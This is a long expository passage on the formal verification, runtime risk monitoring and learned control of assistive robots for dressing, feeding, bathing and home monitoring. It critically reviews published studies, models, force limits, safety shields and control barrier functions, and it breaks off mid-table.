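People get tired, change their minds and walk at different speeds. Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications*, include all of this in their models of people and service robots, mostly in healthcare buildings. They use hybrid automata, which combine a set of modes with equations for quantities that change continuously. The robot's speed v, for example, follows a different equation in each mode, where a is its maximum acceleration:

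- starting: dv/dt = a
- moving: dv/dt = 0
- stopping: dv/dt = −a

Equations also describe the battery charge and the person's fatigue. How quickly someone tires and recovers varies at random within a range that depends on their age group and health. The modelled person can choose to depart from the plan, for example by stopping while the robot leads them somewhere.

The resulting model is too complex to search completely, so the team uses statistical model checking, in which software simulates many random runs and estimates the probability that a mission succeeds within a time limit. A designer can use these estimates to compare plans. In one of the team's examples, the first plan uses a robot with 40% battery, which leads a patient to a waiting room and then brings a medical kit to a doctor. The second uses a robot with 90% battery, which follows the doctor to fetch a kit and then leads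 the patient.

The number of runs determines the precision. A standard formula gives a number that is always enough to estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further out:

n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

Estimating a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs, which are far easier to simulate than to stage physically. But sampling can miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 missions has an 83% chance of appearing in none of those runs, yet in a thousand homes with ten missions a day each, it would happen about every ten days. An exhaustive search would find the fault if the model contained it, so engineers should check the most dangerous faults exhaustively in a simpler model and use sampling for questions such as how often a mission finishes late.

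A model can also differ from the robot's software. At the Robot House, engineers translated existing rules into a model and could have made mistakes. In *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions*, Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2021) instead convert the checked model into the code that controls the robot. This removes one source of human error, but the conversion still has to be correct. It also doesn't make the modelled person more realistic, and the team acknowledges that its model covers only part of what real people do.

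### Comparing predictions with observed runs

Lestingi and colleagues test their model's estimates by running the same missions with a real mobile robot, in some cases with virtual people controlled by an operator. They compare the model's estimated success rate with a Clopper–Pearson interval, the range of success rates compatible with the observed runs.

These intervals are wide when there are few runs. If 18 of 20 runs succeed, the 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%. A model that predicted 75% success and one that predicted 95% would both fit, even though the first predicts five times as many failures. Agreement after 20 runs is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate.

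The handover study by Webster and colleagues had more data, with 88 successes in 100 handovers. This gives an interval of about 80% to 94% for the robot's true success rate. The required 95% and the first formal model's prediction of almost 100% are both above this range, and the first simulation's 80% is at its lower edge. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats the handovers as independent, but all of them came from ten volunteers and the same person may repeat a mistake.

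Webster and colleagues call their approach corroborative because each method checks the others. The formal model covers every order of events but simplifies the world. The simulator runs the robot's real control code with a simulated co-worker and includes physical events such as a dropped object. Experiments use the real robot and real people but can cover only a few situations. When two methods give different results, engineers look for the cause, which may lie in any of the methods or in the requirement.

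A model checker could show that the doorbell can delay the Care-O-bot's medication reminder, and a simulation could estimate how long the delay usually lasts. Only a trial in a home could show whether the person hears the reminder over the television. The project behind the Care-O-bot and BERT 2 studies divided its work similarly. Dixon lists formal verification at Liverpool, simulation at Bristol, and trials with users at Hertfordshire.

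Agreement between methods means little if they share the same wrong assumption. Suppose the formal model and the simulator assume that the user can grip a cup firmly, and all the volunteers in the trials can do so. All three methods may give a success rate of 95%, but the robot may still drop the cup when handing it to a woman with severe arthritis. At least one method has to represent people like the intended user.

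### What the proofs assume

Model checking is good at finding rules that conflict and priorities that leave a task waiting forever. It is much weaker where the result depends on sensors. The Care-O-bot proofs assume perfect sensors, but in a real home the robot could mistake a heavy bag on the sofa for a person watching television. That would only lead to an unwanted offer of company, but a similar mistake in fall detection could leave someone on the floor without help.

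Engineers can include sensor errors in the model. In the three-rule example, they could let the robot miss the alarm at any step. The checker would then find a run in which the robot misses it every time. To rule this out, they could assume that the robot never misses an alarm more than twice in a row. They could also give each miss a probability. Either way, they would need sensor tests to support the numbers they chose, and a proof about the rules would be only as reliable as the data from those tests.

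No company that sells a robot for home care appears to have published a proof of this kind for its product. Care-O-bot was commercially available, but the rules the researchers checked were the Robot House's own. Kim and Kang (2005), cited by Dixon and colleagues, came closer by verifying safety properties for a core part of the Samsung Home Robot. Companies may have unpublished proofs, so an assessor should ask for them, along with the model, the exact properties and the list of assumptions. Without these details, a company's claim that its robot is "formally verified" is of little use, because the kitchen property was true in one model of the Robot House and false in another.

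Defenders of formal methods reply that a wrong assumption is much less dangerous once someone has written it down. If the model assumes that the doorbell never rings, anyone who reads this can object that in this house it rings twice a day. Engineers can then change the model and repeat the check, which takes seconds or minutes, or have software watch for violations once the robot is in use. *Model-Driven Development of Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions* (Lestingi, 2024) describes a way to automate part of this, in which software learns an updated model of human behaviour from field data and designers repeat the analysis with it. Ordinary testing relies on assumptions too, but they often stay hidden in the choice of test cases. For example, relying on fifty successful trials run on quiet afternoons also assumes that nobody comes to the door, but the test report may not mention this.

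This is a good reply, but it covers only assumptions that someone has noticed. The handover team left dropping out of their first formal model, and so assumed, without writing it down, that the robot never drops anything. They discovered the gap through simulation. Engineers can look for such gaps by checking whether the model allows each hazard on the hazard list to happen. If the list includes a power cut while the robot is charging and the model has no power cuts, the proof does not cover that hazard, and the assurance case needs other evidence for it.

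## Checking risk while the robot is working

Risk estimates that engineers make before a robot is used become less accurate as the person, the home and the robot change. Suppose a sleeve snagged in one pull out of ten when a dressing robot was tested. That rate may no longer be accurate if the person holds her arm lower when she is tired, starts wearing thicker jumpers in winter, or if the robot's force sensor drifts. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026) warn in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* that outdated probabilities give misleading results and lead to wrong decisions about how a system should adapt. A runtime monitor can keep these probabilities current by recording what happens in use.

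The monitor's own sensors need checking too. In *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, Wherton, Stockwell and colleagues (2025) studied three English council areas and found that batteries ran flat, sensors fell off walls and people unplugged the hub. In one area, staff could not read battery levels remotely and had to visit every six months. If a bedroom sensor stops sending signals, the monitor should report a possible fault instead of treating the person as asleep.

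*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying, for each condition a robot monitors, the assumption being checked, the signal, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who resolves the event. For the dressing robot, the assumption is that the sleeve slides freely, and the signal is the pulling force. Rafiq and colleagues treat a pull above 15 N as a potential snag and one above 35 N as hazardous, at which point the arm pauses. In one logged trial, the arm took about five milliseconds to pause.

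### Ten states, from dressing to abort

This force control reacts only once the sleeve has caught, so Rafiq and colleagues designed another layer of software that estimates how the task is likely to end. It uses a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

| State | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| Dressing | Dressing continues or finishes, the robot detects a potential snag, or a snag escalates undetected |
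| Potential snag | The robot keeps watching, chooses a response or misses an escalation |
| Undetected escalation | Abort |
| Choosing a response | Ask the person, free the sleeve itself, or abort |
| Asking the person | The snag is resolved, or the robot chooses again |
| Freeing the sleeve itself | The snag is resolved, the robot retries, or it runs out of time and aborts |
| Snag resolved | Back to dressing |
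| Dressing complete | Home position |
| Abort | Home position |
| Home position | Wait, or start again |

Engineers do not know most of these probabilities in advance, so they leave them as symbols. Before the robot is used, the model-checking tools PRISM and PARAM produce formulas for the chance of a given outcome. During dressing, the robot only has to put its latest estimates into the formulas, which is much quicker than running a model checker again.

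A small part of the model shows how this works. When the robot chooses a response to a snag, let h be the chance that it asks the person and r the chance that it tries to free the sleeve itself. Otherwise it aborts. If the person's help fails with probability f and the robot's own attempts succeed with probability q, the chance R of resolving the snag satisfies:

R = h(1 − f) + hfR + rq, so R = (h(1 − f) + rq)/(1 − hf)

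Rafiq and colleagues set h to 0.65 and r to 0.05 for one of their plots. If f is 0.2 and q is 0.9, the robot resolves about 65% of snags. If it then learns that the person's help fails half the time, it raises f to 0.5, and the share of snags it resolves falls to 55%.

The framework's requirements include a less than 10% probability of aborting and at least a 90% probability of completing the task. If the risk of escalation passes 0.5, the robot either aborts or switches to a compliant mode, in which the arm yields and moves more slowly and gently. Below that level, it continues dressing or tries to recover.

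These limits do not fit together well. In the model, an undetected escalation always ends in an abort, so the risk breaks the abort requirement once it exceeds 10%, long before it reaches 50%. The framework also has a cost alert for the same event, set at 0.3. With the stated penalty of 10 per escalation, that level corresponds to a risk of only 3%. Engineers would need to choose one limit based on the injuries that an escalation can cause.

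The completion requirement is too easy to meet. After an abort, the modelled robot returns home and can start again, so it is certain to finish eventually if every attempt has some chance of success. A better requirement would be that the robot finishes without aborting first in at least 90% of sessions.

### Updating the chance of a snag

To update a probability, the robot combines its starting estimate with what it has observed. The starting estimate counts as a chosen number of earlier observations. Suppose it is 0.10, weighted as ten observations, and the sleeve then snags in three of five pulls. If all five pulls count equally:

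new estimate = (10/15) × 0.10 + (5/15) × 0.60 ≈ 0.27

The 0.27 is the chance of a snag, which the robot still has to put into the formulas for escalation and abort. Even if every snag escalated, the chance of escalation would be 0.27, below the 0.5 limit, so the robot would carry on. The abort limit is stricter. If 40% of snags ended in an abort, the risk of abort on each pull would rise from 4% to about 11%, and the robot should switch to compliant mode. The arm pauses if a pull exceeds 35 N, whatever the estimate is.

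The updated estimate depends heavily on the weight given to the starting estimate. If the starting estimate counted as two observations instead of ten, the same five pulls would raise it to 0.46. With the original weight, raising the estimate from 0.10 to 0.5 would take eight snags in a row.

Rafiq and colleagues also give recent events more weight, so that the robot responds when someone's behaviour changes. They don't specify how quickly older events should lose weight. If each pull counts half as much as the one after it, the estimate is about 0.37 when the three snags came last and 0.14 when they came first. The robot therefore reacts faster to a stiffening arm and gives less weight to early snags once the person has found a comfortable position.

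However, this makes the estimate unstable over longer periods. After 99 smooth pulls, a single snag would raise it to 0.46, compared with 0.02 under equal weighting. The formula uses the full count of 100 pulls to set how much the estimate relies on the data, even though the latest pull supplies half of the weighted evidence. Engineers could discount old pulls much more slowly, or reduce the number of observations in the formula to match the weights.

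### How much five pulls can show

Three snags in five pulls are compatible with a true snag rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Adding the starting estimate narrows the 95% range to between 8% and 51%. This narrower range is valid only if the starting estimate suits this person, and an estimate from healthy volunteers may not. The range should also be wider if all three snags had the same cause, such as a watch strap.

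*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) notes that with few observations, the range for a property may include the limit that the property has to meet. In this example, if every snag escalated, the estimate of 27% would satisfy the 50% limit, but the upper end of the range would not. In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) calculate with ranges because errors in single numbers can grow as the calculation proceeds and lead a robot to an invalid decision. They applied the method to an underwater inspection and repair robot. For very rare events, such as a major failure, the method needs only rough bounds on the starting estimate.

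Skurka, Junges and colleagues go further in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026), building monitors that use the highest risk compatible with their ranges. These monitors are cautious as long as the system's real behaviour lies within the ranges, but they raise more false alarms.

A few observations can justify a cautious, easily reversed step, such as slackening the sleeve, but not pulling harder or removing a safeguard. Five pulls without a snag are still compatible with a snag rate of up to about 45%.

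### What the researchers tested

Rafiq and colleagues tested the force control on a real arm in a Sheffield laboratory, with two healthy participants from the research group. They caused the snags on purpose, for example by trapping the fabric against the robot's frame.

| Response | Trials | Severe snags | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the person to help | 12 | 31 | 25 resolved, 6 aborts |
| Free the sleeve automatically | 9 | 23 | 20 resolved, 3 aborts after running out of time |
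| Slow down after a report of pain | 3 | None reported | 1 completed, 2 aborted |
| None | 3 | 61 | Forces of about 40 to 60 N, and the person pressed the emergency stop every time |

The last row is good evidence for monitoring force. But nine of the 21 trials (43%) in which the robot responded to snags ended in an abort, far above the 10% limit. Severe snags should be less common in ordinary dressing, so these trials cannot show whether the robot would meet the limit in a home.

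Rafiq and colleagues evaluated the probability model by plotting its formulas for different probabilities, without running it on a robot or involving participants. They chose simulation to check a further requirement, completion within a time limit in at least 95% of cases, but report no simulation results. They also acknowledge that the model does not fully capture the arm's continuous motion. Nobody has yet shown that updating the estimates during dressing reduces snags or pain.

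### Monitoring someone's daily routine

Formal methods can also check what a person does at home. Contreras, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalised Formal Verification Framework for Monitoring Activities of Daily Living*, studied people aged 67 to 97 who lived independently in Edinburgh. They interviewed each person about their routines, fitted 15 to 24 motion and contact sensors, and collected data for one to three weeks. They wrote each routine as a rule in temporal logic, and a model checker compared the rule with the recorded events in overlapping 20-minute windows. If a routine did not occur as expected, the checker produced the sequence of events that broke the rule.

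The published results cover two people in their late sixties for a week each. There were three routines, and three of the 21 daily checks failed:

- A participant walked to the bathroom, went back into the corridor and then returned to close the shower door. They had probably showered as usual.
- On a Sunday, the same participant had not opened the fridge by 9:30 to get salad for their pets.
- The other participant was due to go to the medicine dispenser between 7:00 and 9:00, but did not enter the lounge on the way there until after 9:50.

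Only the late medicine suggests a possible health risk. Widening the time window to 10:30 would probably have prevented that alert, but it would also hide real delays. Neither a passed check nor an entry in a robot's medication log proves that the person took the medicine.

Contreras and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate, and they ran the checks after collecting the data, so nobody had to respond to a live alert. If one check in seven failed in everyday use, a home with ten checks a day would average more than one alert a day.

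The framework can also detect sensor faults. One rule is that anyone who goes from the bedroom to the bathroom must pass through the corridor, so a missing corridor signal points to a broken sensor. A similar rule for the kitchen sometimes failed when the participant opened the bin, probably because the motion sensor did not pick up movement there.

Live alerts create much more work. In *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place*, Fritz, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026) monitored 48 people on low incomes in the US Pacific Northwest, nearly all for six months. Their system used fixed rules to detect changes in sleep, kitchen use and other habits. It produced 4,719 alerts, about one every two days in each home, and 93% needed no action. Health workers contacted participants 1,060 times and intervened 72 times, mostly with simple advice.

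An alert could be correct even if it needed no action, since the person may really have slept badly. Fritz and colleagues also found that one participant took the absence of an alert as a sign that she was well, despite her recent symptoms.

False-alarm rates measured in laboratories are hard to apply to homes. *Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection* reports two false alarms in 80 scripted trials of everyday movements, both when someone lay down quickly. The experiment did not measure false alarms per hour, so it cannot show how often the system would disturb someone in a normal week.

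### Choosing a response

An accurate warning helps only if the robot can still do something useful. *Physical AI* (2026) stresses that detecting a risk does not by itself prevent harm, and that stopping safely leaves the task unfinished.

Slowing the robot down gives the person more time to react, but it prolongs an uncomfortable task, and a caught sleeve can still eventually pull with the same force. Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models*, model a dressing robot that chooses between fast and slow dressing. Slow dressing is more likely to succeed if the person is not all right, but the robot relies on an imperfect classifier to judge this. If the classifier labels a grimace as a smile, the robot may choose fast dressing when it should dress the person slowly.

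**Asking** keeps the person in control and can solve problems the robot does not understand. It can cause harm if the robot waits for an answer while the sleeve is still tight, or acts on an answer from someone who misunderstood the question. The robot should release the tension before it asks, and it needs a safe default if nobody replies.

Retrying can spare the person effort, but each attempt may repeat the harmful pull. In one logged trial, the force crossed 35 N four times during about 40 seconds of trying to free the same sleeve. A time limit alone therefore gives poor protection, so the robot should also limit the number of hard pulls. In the model by Calinescu and colleagues, the robot retries a failed dressing only if the person agrees.

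Stopping a robot while it is dressing someone prevents further pulling but may leave the person cold, with one arm in a jacket. In the same trial, the robot opened its gripper when time ran out, releasing the sleeve. A robot carrying a hot drink needs a different fallback. *Physical AI* suggests setting the mug on a suitable surface, if one is within reach, and then checking whether the task can continue.

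**Calling someone** is essential if the person cannot get free or may be injured, but the call may go unanswered. In the study by Fritz and colleagues, participants answered fewer than one in ten email or text alerts and much preferred phone calls. Staff told Wherton and colleagues they worried that relatives might become too exhausted to respond. Frequent calls for minor problems make this more likely. Of 4,409 alarms from 216 users of a Czech emergency service, 55.3% were accidental and only 16.6% needed intervention, according to *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses*.

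If a sleeve snags, it makes sense for the robot to slacken the fabric, ask the person whether to try again, and retry gently once if she agrees. If the sleeve is still caught, the robot should let go and call for help. If the robot suspects a fall, it should ask the person whether she is hurt and call someone within a minute or so if she does not answer.

A single fault can disable several of these protections. If the dressing robot's force sensor reads too low, the arm may not pause at 35 N, and the probability model will also undercount snags. A gripper that mechanically releases the sleeve above a set force would still work, because it does not depend on the sensor.

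## Using learned control and bounding what it may do

Engineers can describe a rigid box's position and orientation with three numbers each, but a sleeve takes many more because each fold can move separately. How the cloth slides depends on its stretch, its friction and the arm inside it, which the sleeve hides from the camera as it goes on. Food is difficult because different foods need different movements. A fork can skewer a strawberry, but it has to twirl spaghetti and scoop mashed potato.

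Handwritten control rules can work when conditions vary little. *One Policy to Dress Them All* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned dressing policy with a planner that followed handwritten rules, both in simulation. The planner did well when the arm was fairly straight and badly when the shoulder or elbow was sharply bent. Many people who need help with dressing cannot straighten their arm on request, so a robot that dresses them has to handle bent positions.

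### How engineers train a policy

In imitation learning, a person steers the robot through the task many times while software records the camera images and the movements. Engineers then adjust a neural network until it produces similar movements from similar images. They don't have to write equations for how cloth moves, but the robot may make mistakes if it drifts into a situation that wasn't in the demonstrations.

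In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward. Wang and colleagues trained theirs in simulation, where failed attempts can't hurt anyone. The reward grew as the sleeve moved up the arm. Progress along the upper arm counted five times as much as along the forearm, which encouraged the policy to turn at the elbow. The team first trained separate policies for small ranges of arm positions, then a single policy that reproduced them all.

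Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Engineers train them on large collections of recordings from many robots and places, so that a skill learned with one cup may carry over to another.

### Dressing

Even a perfect score on a mannequin is weak evidence of how well a dressing policy will work on people. Wang and colleagues' policy pulled a sleeve up to a marker near the shoulder in all 50 trials on a mannequin. They also tested it on 17 people aged 19 to 29, who held their right arm still in one of five positions, with the robot already holding the garment. In 425 trials, the sleeve covered an average of 86% of the arm but reached the marker only 57% of the time. The mannequin's arm was in an easy position, but the policy did worse with people even when their arms were in a similar position, perhaps because people's arms differ in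 shape and never stay perfectly still.

In many of the failures, the cloth caught on the arm. The simulated garments stretched more and slid more easily than the real ones, so in simulation the robot could pull too high above the arm and still succeed.

*Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023) adds a second network that predicts how much force each possible movement would put on the person, and the robot discards movements predicted to exceed 5.4 N. Because simulators model cloth forces poorly, the team trained this network on 264 real dressing trials with 11 people. In tests on ten new people aged 19 to 36, the force exceeded the limit by 0.089 N on average, counting every moment below the limit as zero. Two policies without this check averaged 0.34 and 0.39 N. The robot also dressed more of the arm with the check, 81% compared with 71% for the others, because a robot that avoids snags gets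 further. But an average can hide a hard pull, since an average excess of 0.089 N over 100 steps could come from a single pull of 14.3 N.

Both policies rely on the person keeping still. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained a simulation-trained policy on 192 real trials with eight people, adding force readings as an input. They tested it on 12 people who moved their arm during dressing, for example to scratch their head or use a phone. The robot dressed 85% of the arm on average in 168 trials.

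When participants lowered their arm, the average fell to 60%. The sleeve hid almost the whole arm from the camera, and some participants pulled the garment and the gripper down hard. This is worrying because a tired or weak person is likely to let their arm sink. Hao and colleagues also compared their policy with the force veto in a simulation with moving arms. The veto works less well when the arm's next position can't be predicted. In this simulation, it raised the share of the upper arm dressed only from 36% to 37%, while the new policy reached 64%.

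Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dressing in Motion*, used imitation learning instead. They recorded 210 demonstrations on people who kept still, and added software that follows the uncovered part of the arm and shifts the robot's planned movement with it. In 36 trials with nine people, the robot got the sleeve onto the arm 89% of the time, though the true rate could plausibly be from about 74% to 97%. It dressed the whole arm when people waved or moved their arm up and down, but only half of it on average when they reached out to take an object. The result for each movement comes from only about six trials.

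| Dressing policy | Participants | Trials | Average share of arm dressed | Force that ends a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in simulation, arm still (2023) | 17, aged 19 to 29 | 425 | 86% | None given |
| With a force veto, arm still (2023) | 10, aged 19 to 36 | 80 | 81% | 15 N |
| Retrained with force readings, arm moving (2025) | 12, aged 21 to 39 | 168 | 85% | 18 N |
| Trained by imitation, arm moving (2026) | 9, ages not given | 36 | 88% | 120 N |

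The percentages are not directly comparable because the garments, positions and movements differed. The last column matters more for a frail user. The 2026 policy does not use force readings to choose its movements, and its cut-off of 120 N is more than six times that of the 2025 policy.

Among the tests in the table that report ages, the oldest participant was 39. *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Clegg, Erickson and colleagues, 2019) came closer to the intended users by simulating people with weakness on one side, involuntary arm movements or a limited range of motion. Training a policy for a specific impairment greatly improved its performance. In the physical test, the robot dressed another robot's arm, so the test could not show whether being dressed this way would tire or hurt a person.

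### Feeding

Feeding studies have involved more people with disabilities. *FLAIR* (2024) describes a robot with seven skills, such as skewering, twirling and cutting. A language model chooses the next food according to the user's wishes, and handwritten rules choose the skills needed to pick it up. On photographs of plates from the team's user study, the rules picked the right action 82% of the time, compared with 72% for a trained image classifier and 52% for a vision-language model that chose the action directly. Learning is not always better than rules. An engineer can easily write down that spread-out noodles need pushing together before twirling, but not how to recognise noodles in a photograph.

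Forty-two people without mobility limitations rated the robot's choices of food. Only one person with severe mobility limitations, a 44-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis, ate a meal with it. She said she often kept her preferences to herself to avoid burdening her human carers.

The robot in *FEAST* (2025) builds on this work and can also bring a drink or a cloth to the user's mouth. Two people with disabilities used it at home for six meals over several days. It picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts and brought it to the mouth in 70 of 76. Researchers had to intervene 18 times, mostly because of hardware problems or faults in the web interface. An average of three interventions per meal is too many for someone eating alone.

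In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues tested another robot with six people aged 42 to 62 with motor impairments. It picked up 65% to 88% of bites, depending on the person. Each bite took between one minute and almost two and a half, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.

One of the six then used the robot at home for ten meals. It picked up at least 80% of bites by itself in only five of them. Light reflecting off his forehead interfered with the face detector, so a caregiver put a cap on him. At other times he steered the fork to his mouth himself, because he did not want the robot near his eyes when it could not locate his face reliably. He found the robot empowering despite these faults, but someone with dementia might not notice the danger or know how to take over.

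VoicePilot, a speech interface for a feeding robot, is the clearest exception to the lack of older participants. Its developers tested it with 11 older adults. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) notes that VoicePilot mainly handles commands given in sequence. Its language model turns speech into instructions for a commercial robot, so the study is evidence about speaking to such a robot, not about learned movement.

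Learned timing can also make meals more comfortable. *WAFFLE* (2025) uses wearable sensors to detect when someone has finished chewing. All 15 participants found its timing appropriate when they ate alone, compared with eight for a fixed interval. When they ate in company, 13 of 15 approved of each method.

### Bathing

Bathing robots rely less on learned movement. *RABBIT* (Madan, Valdez and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary and thermal cameras to distinguish dry, soapy and wet skin, but the team designed the washing movements after watching how carers work. Twelve people tried it, including one with severe mobility limitations. *SkinGrip* (Liu, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2024) describes a soft gripper that senses nearby skin and adapts to the shape of a limb. In 96 trials with 12 people, the gripper cleaned 88.8% of the intended area on arms and 81.4% on legs, far more than a rigid tool.

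*Multidimensional Capacitive Sensing for Robot-Assisted Dressing and Bathing* (2019) describes an earlier robot that used a trained model to estimate a limb's position from electrical sensing. It wiped arms and legs with an average force below 6 N, but the team had to raise the robot's force cut-off to 20 N because washing needs continuous contact.

Washing also involves holding someone steady. *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026) reports that when carers used both hands, most of the high pressures came from the supporting hand rather than the wiping hand. A force limit suited to wiping may therefore be too low for the hand that stops someone from rolling over. The team has so far transferred the recorded movements only to a mannequin and warns that a system for people must allow for constant changes of position.

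### General robot models in unfamiliar homes

A policy trained only for dressing cannot clear a table. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence published π0.5, a vision-language-action model that controlled two-armed wheeled robots as they tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That data included about 400 hours of such robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, as well as data from other robots and the web. The robots did not always succeed on the first attempt. Sun and colleagues cite the 2026 successor, π0.7, as an example of how learned control could handle soft objects such as cloth.

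General models can therefore do some housework in a home they have never seen, which no handwritten controller has done as broadly. But the chance of a mistake grows with the length of the task. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. It can pick up a dropped sock, but it cannot undo a spilled cup of hot tea. None of the dressing, feeding or bathing tests above used a general model to control movements in contact with a person's body, so success at housework is no evidence that such a model could safely wash someone.

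### Limits in hardware and penalties in training

The most dependable way to bound a policy is to make dangerous force physically impossible. In *FEAST*, the fork holder has a weak point that breaks under excessive force, leaving only the tip in the user's mouth. This works however badly the policy behaves, but it protects only against force that passes through the fork, not if the robot's elbow hits the person.

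Software can stop a robot at different force limits for different tasks. In Nanavati and colleagues' system, the limit is 1 N while the fork approaches the face, 50 N while the robot picks up food, and 4 N otherwise. Separate software stops the arm if it goes half a second without confirmation that the force sensor and emergency stop are working. An arm moving at 10 cm per second would travel 5 cm in that time, so the delay limits how fast the robot should move near a face.

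Engineers can also discourage force during training by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Hao and colleagues used:

penalty = 0.1 × (force / 8 N)², up to a maximum of 0.1

The penalty is 0.025 for a force of 4 N and 0.1 for a force of either 8 N or 80 N. The policy therefore learns to prefer gentle contact, but not to treat severe force as worse than moderate force, so the separate 18 N stop has to prevent the severe cases.

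*SafeVLA* (Zhang et al., 2025) trains a vision-language-action model with a limit on unsafe behaviour instead of a simple penalty. Training maximises expected reward while keeping the expected score for safety violations below a set level. In simulated homes, this cut the total violation score by 83.58% compared with the best earlier method, and the robot succeeded at its tasks slightly more often. The limit applies to an average, so violations can still happen. If the earlier method caused 100 equally scored violations, the new one would cause about 16. The simulated hazards mainly concern damage to the robot and its surroundings, so the result does not transfer to pressure on skin.

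### Vetoing an action

A shield is a safety filter that blocks a policy's unsafe actions, so it needs a safe alternative. The force veto in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* doesn't have one. If every movement it considers is predicted to exceed the force limit, the robot carries out the one with the lowest predicted force. If a sleeve is badly caught, the robot could choose a movement with a predicted force of 12 N over one of 14 N, and its separate 15 N stop would not yet apply.

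The veto also depends on a learned prediction. The prediction's average error was 0.006 N for people in its training data and 0.048 N for new people. Both errors are tiny compared with the 5.4 N limit, but they were measured on people aged 50 or under who kept still, and an average is a poor guide to the error in a rare snag. The team expects the model to work for older people if it is trained on data from them, and hopes to test this.

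### A barrier around the person

A control barrier function lets engineers prove a limit instead of predicting it. They define a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. For an arm approaching a person, h can be the distance d between them minus a margin of 0.1 m. The robot may take only actions that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left-hand side is how fast h changes, and the engineers choose the positive number α. The robot may approach quickly when it is far from the person. As h shrinks, the permitted approach speed falls, and at h = 0 the distance may no longer decrease. If the robot starts with a positive h and always satisfies the condition, h stays at or above its starting value times e^(−αt), which is never negative.

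If the arm approaches at speed v and the person moves towards it at speed w, the distance shrinks at v + w. The condition then becomes:

v ≤ α(d − 0.1) − w

With α set to 2 per second, the arm may approach at these speeds:

| Distance | Person keeps still | Person leans in at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 0.80 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.30 m/s | Arm must stop |
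| 0.15 m | 0.10 m/s | Arm must retreat at 0.20 m/s |

If the policy outputs a speed of 0.6 m/s when the robot is 0.30 m from a person who is still, the filter reduces the speed to 0.4 m/s. It does not change slower movements, so it restricts the policy only as much as the condition requires.

The proof assumes that the robot knows the distance. If its camera overestimated the distance by 0.1 m, the filter would let the arm creep forward until the measured distance was 0.1 m and the real distance was zero. Engineers can subtract the largest expected error from every reading, but they have to find that error through tests in realistic conditions. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that reliable sensing in homes often requires combining radar, cameras and sound. The motors must also respond quickly enough. In the first row of the table, the arm must be able to brake at 1.6 m/s².

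An assumption about the person's speed is harder to justify. If the filter assumes the person could move at up to 1.6 m/s at any moment, the arm cannot come within 0.9 m, which makes feeding impossible. If it assumes at most 0.1 m/s, the fork can get within 15 cm of the face, but the guarantee fails when the person coughs and jerks forward. Engineers therefore have to accept a weaker guarantee if they want the robot to feed someone.

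For dressing, engineers can apply the barrier to force instead of distance. Take a limit of 18 N and a current pull of 10 N, and assume that the sleeve adds 500 N of pull for every metre the gripper moves. With α still at 2 per second, the gripper may move at most:

2 × (18 − 10) / 500 = 0.032 m/s

This holds only if the filter updates much faster than the policy it limits. The policy by Hao and colleagues takes about a second per step. If a filter ran at the same pace, the gripper would move 3.2 cm before the next check and the pull would rise to 26 N. The filter also cannot stop the person from pulling on the sleeve, as some participants did when they lowered their arm, so the robot's arm has to yield when that happens.

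### Keeping a safe stop available

Reachability analysis calculates every position that the robot and the person could reach within a short time. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) uses it to shield a learned policy. Before each step, the software checks the proposed movement followed by a full stop. The robot takes the step only if it would stop before the person could reach it. Otherwise, it carries out the stop checked one step earlier, so a verified stop is always available.

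Suppose the arm moves at 0.5 m/s for 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.2 seconds to brake, covering about 10 cm in total. A person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 48 cm in that time, so together they could close a gap of about 58 cm. The software therefore approves the step if the person is 70 cm away but not if she is 50 cm away.

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with recorded human movements. It prevented collisions that would otherwise have ended training runs early, so the policy also learned its task better. The shield guarantees that the arm will be stationary when the person reaches it. She can still hurt herself by falling against it, and in a fall she may move faster than 1.6 m/s.

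A robot that must stop before contact cannot pull a sleeve onto someone's arm. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, a later work from the same research group, therefore allows some contact. Its method calculates whether the robot's arm could clamp a body part or only bump it, and checks that the arm's energy stays below the limit for that kind of contact. The safety proof depends on those limits being right, but they are based on data from healthy working-age adults and do not cover cloth dragging over skin. For dressing, the verified fallback would have to slacken the sleeve as well as stop the arm.

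### Proofs and test results

| Method | What supports it | What has to be true in the home |
|---|---|---|
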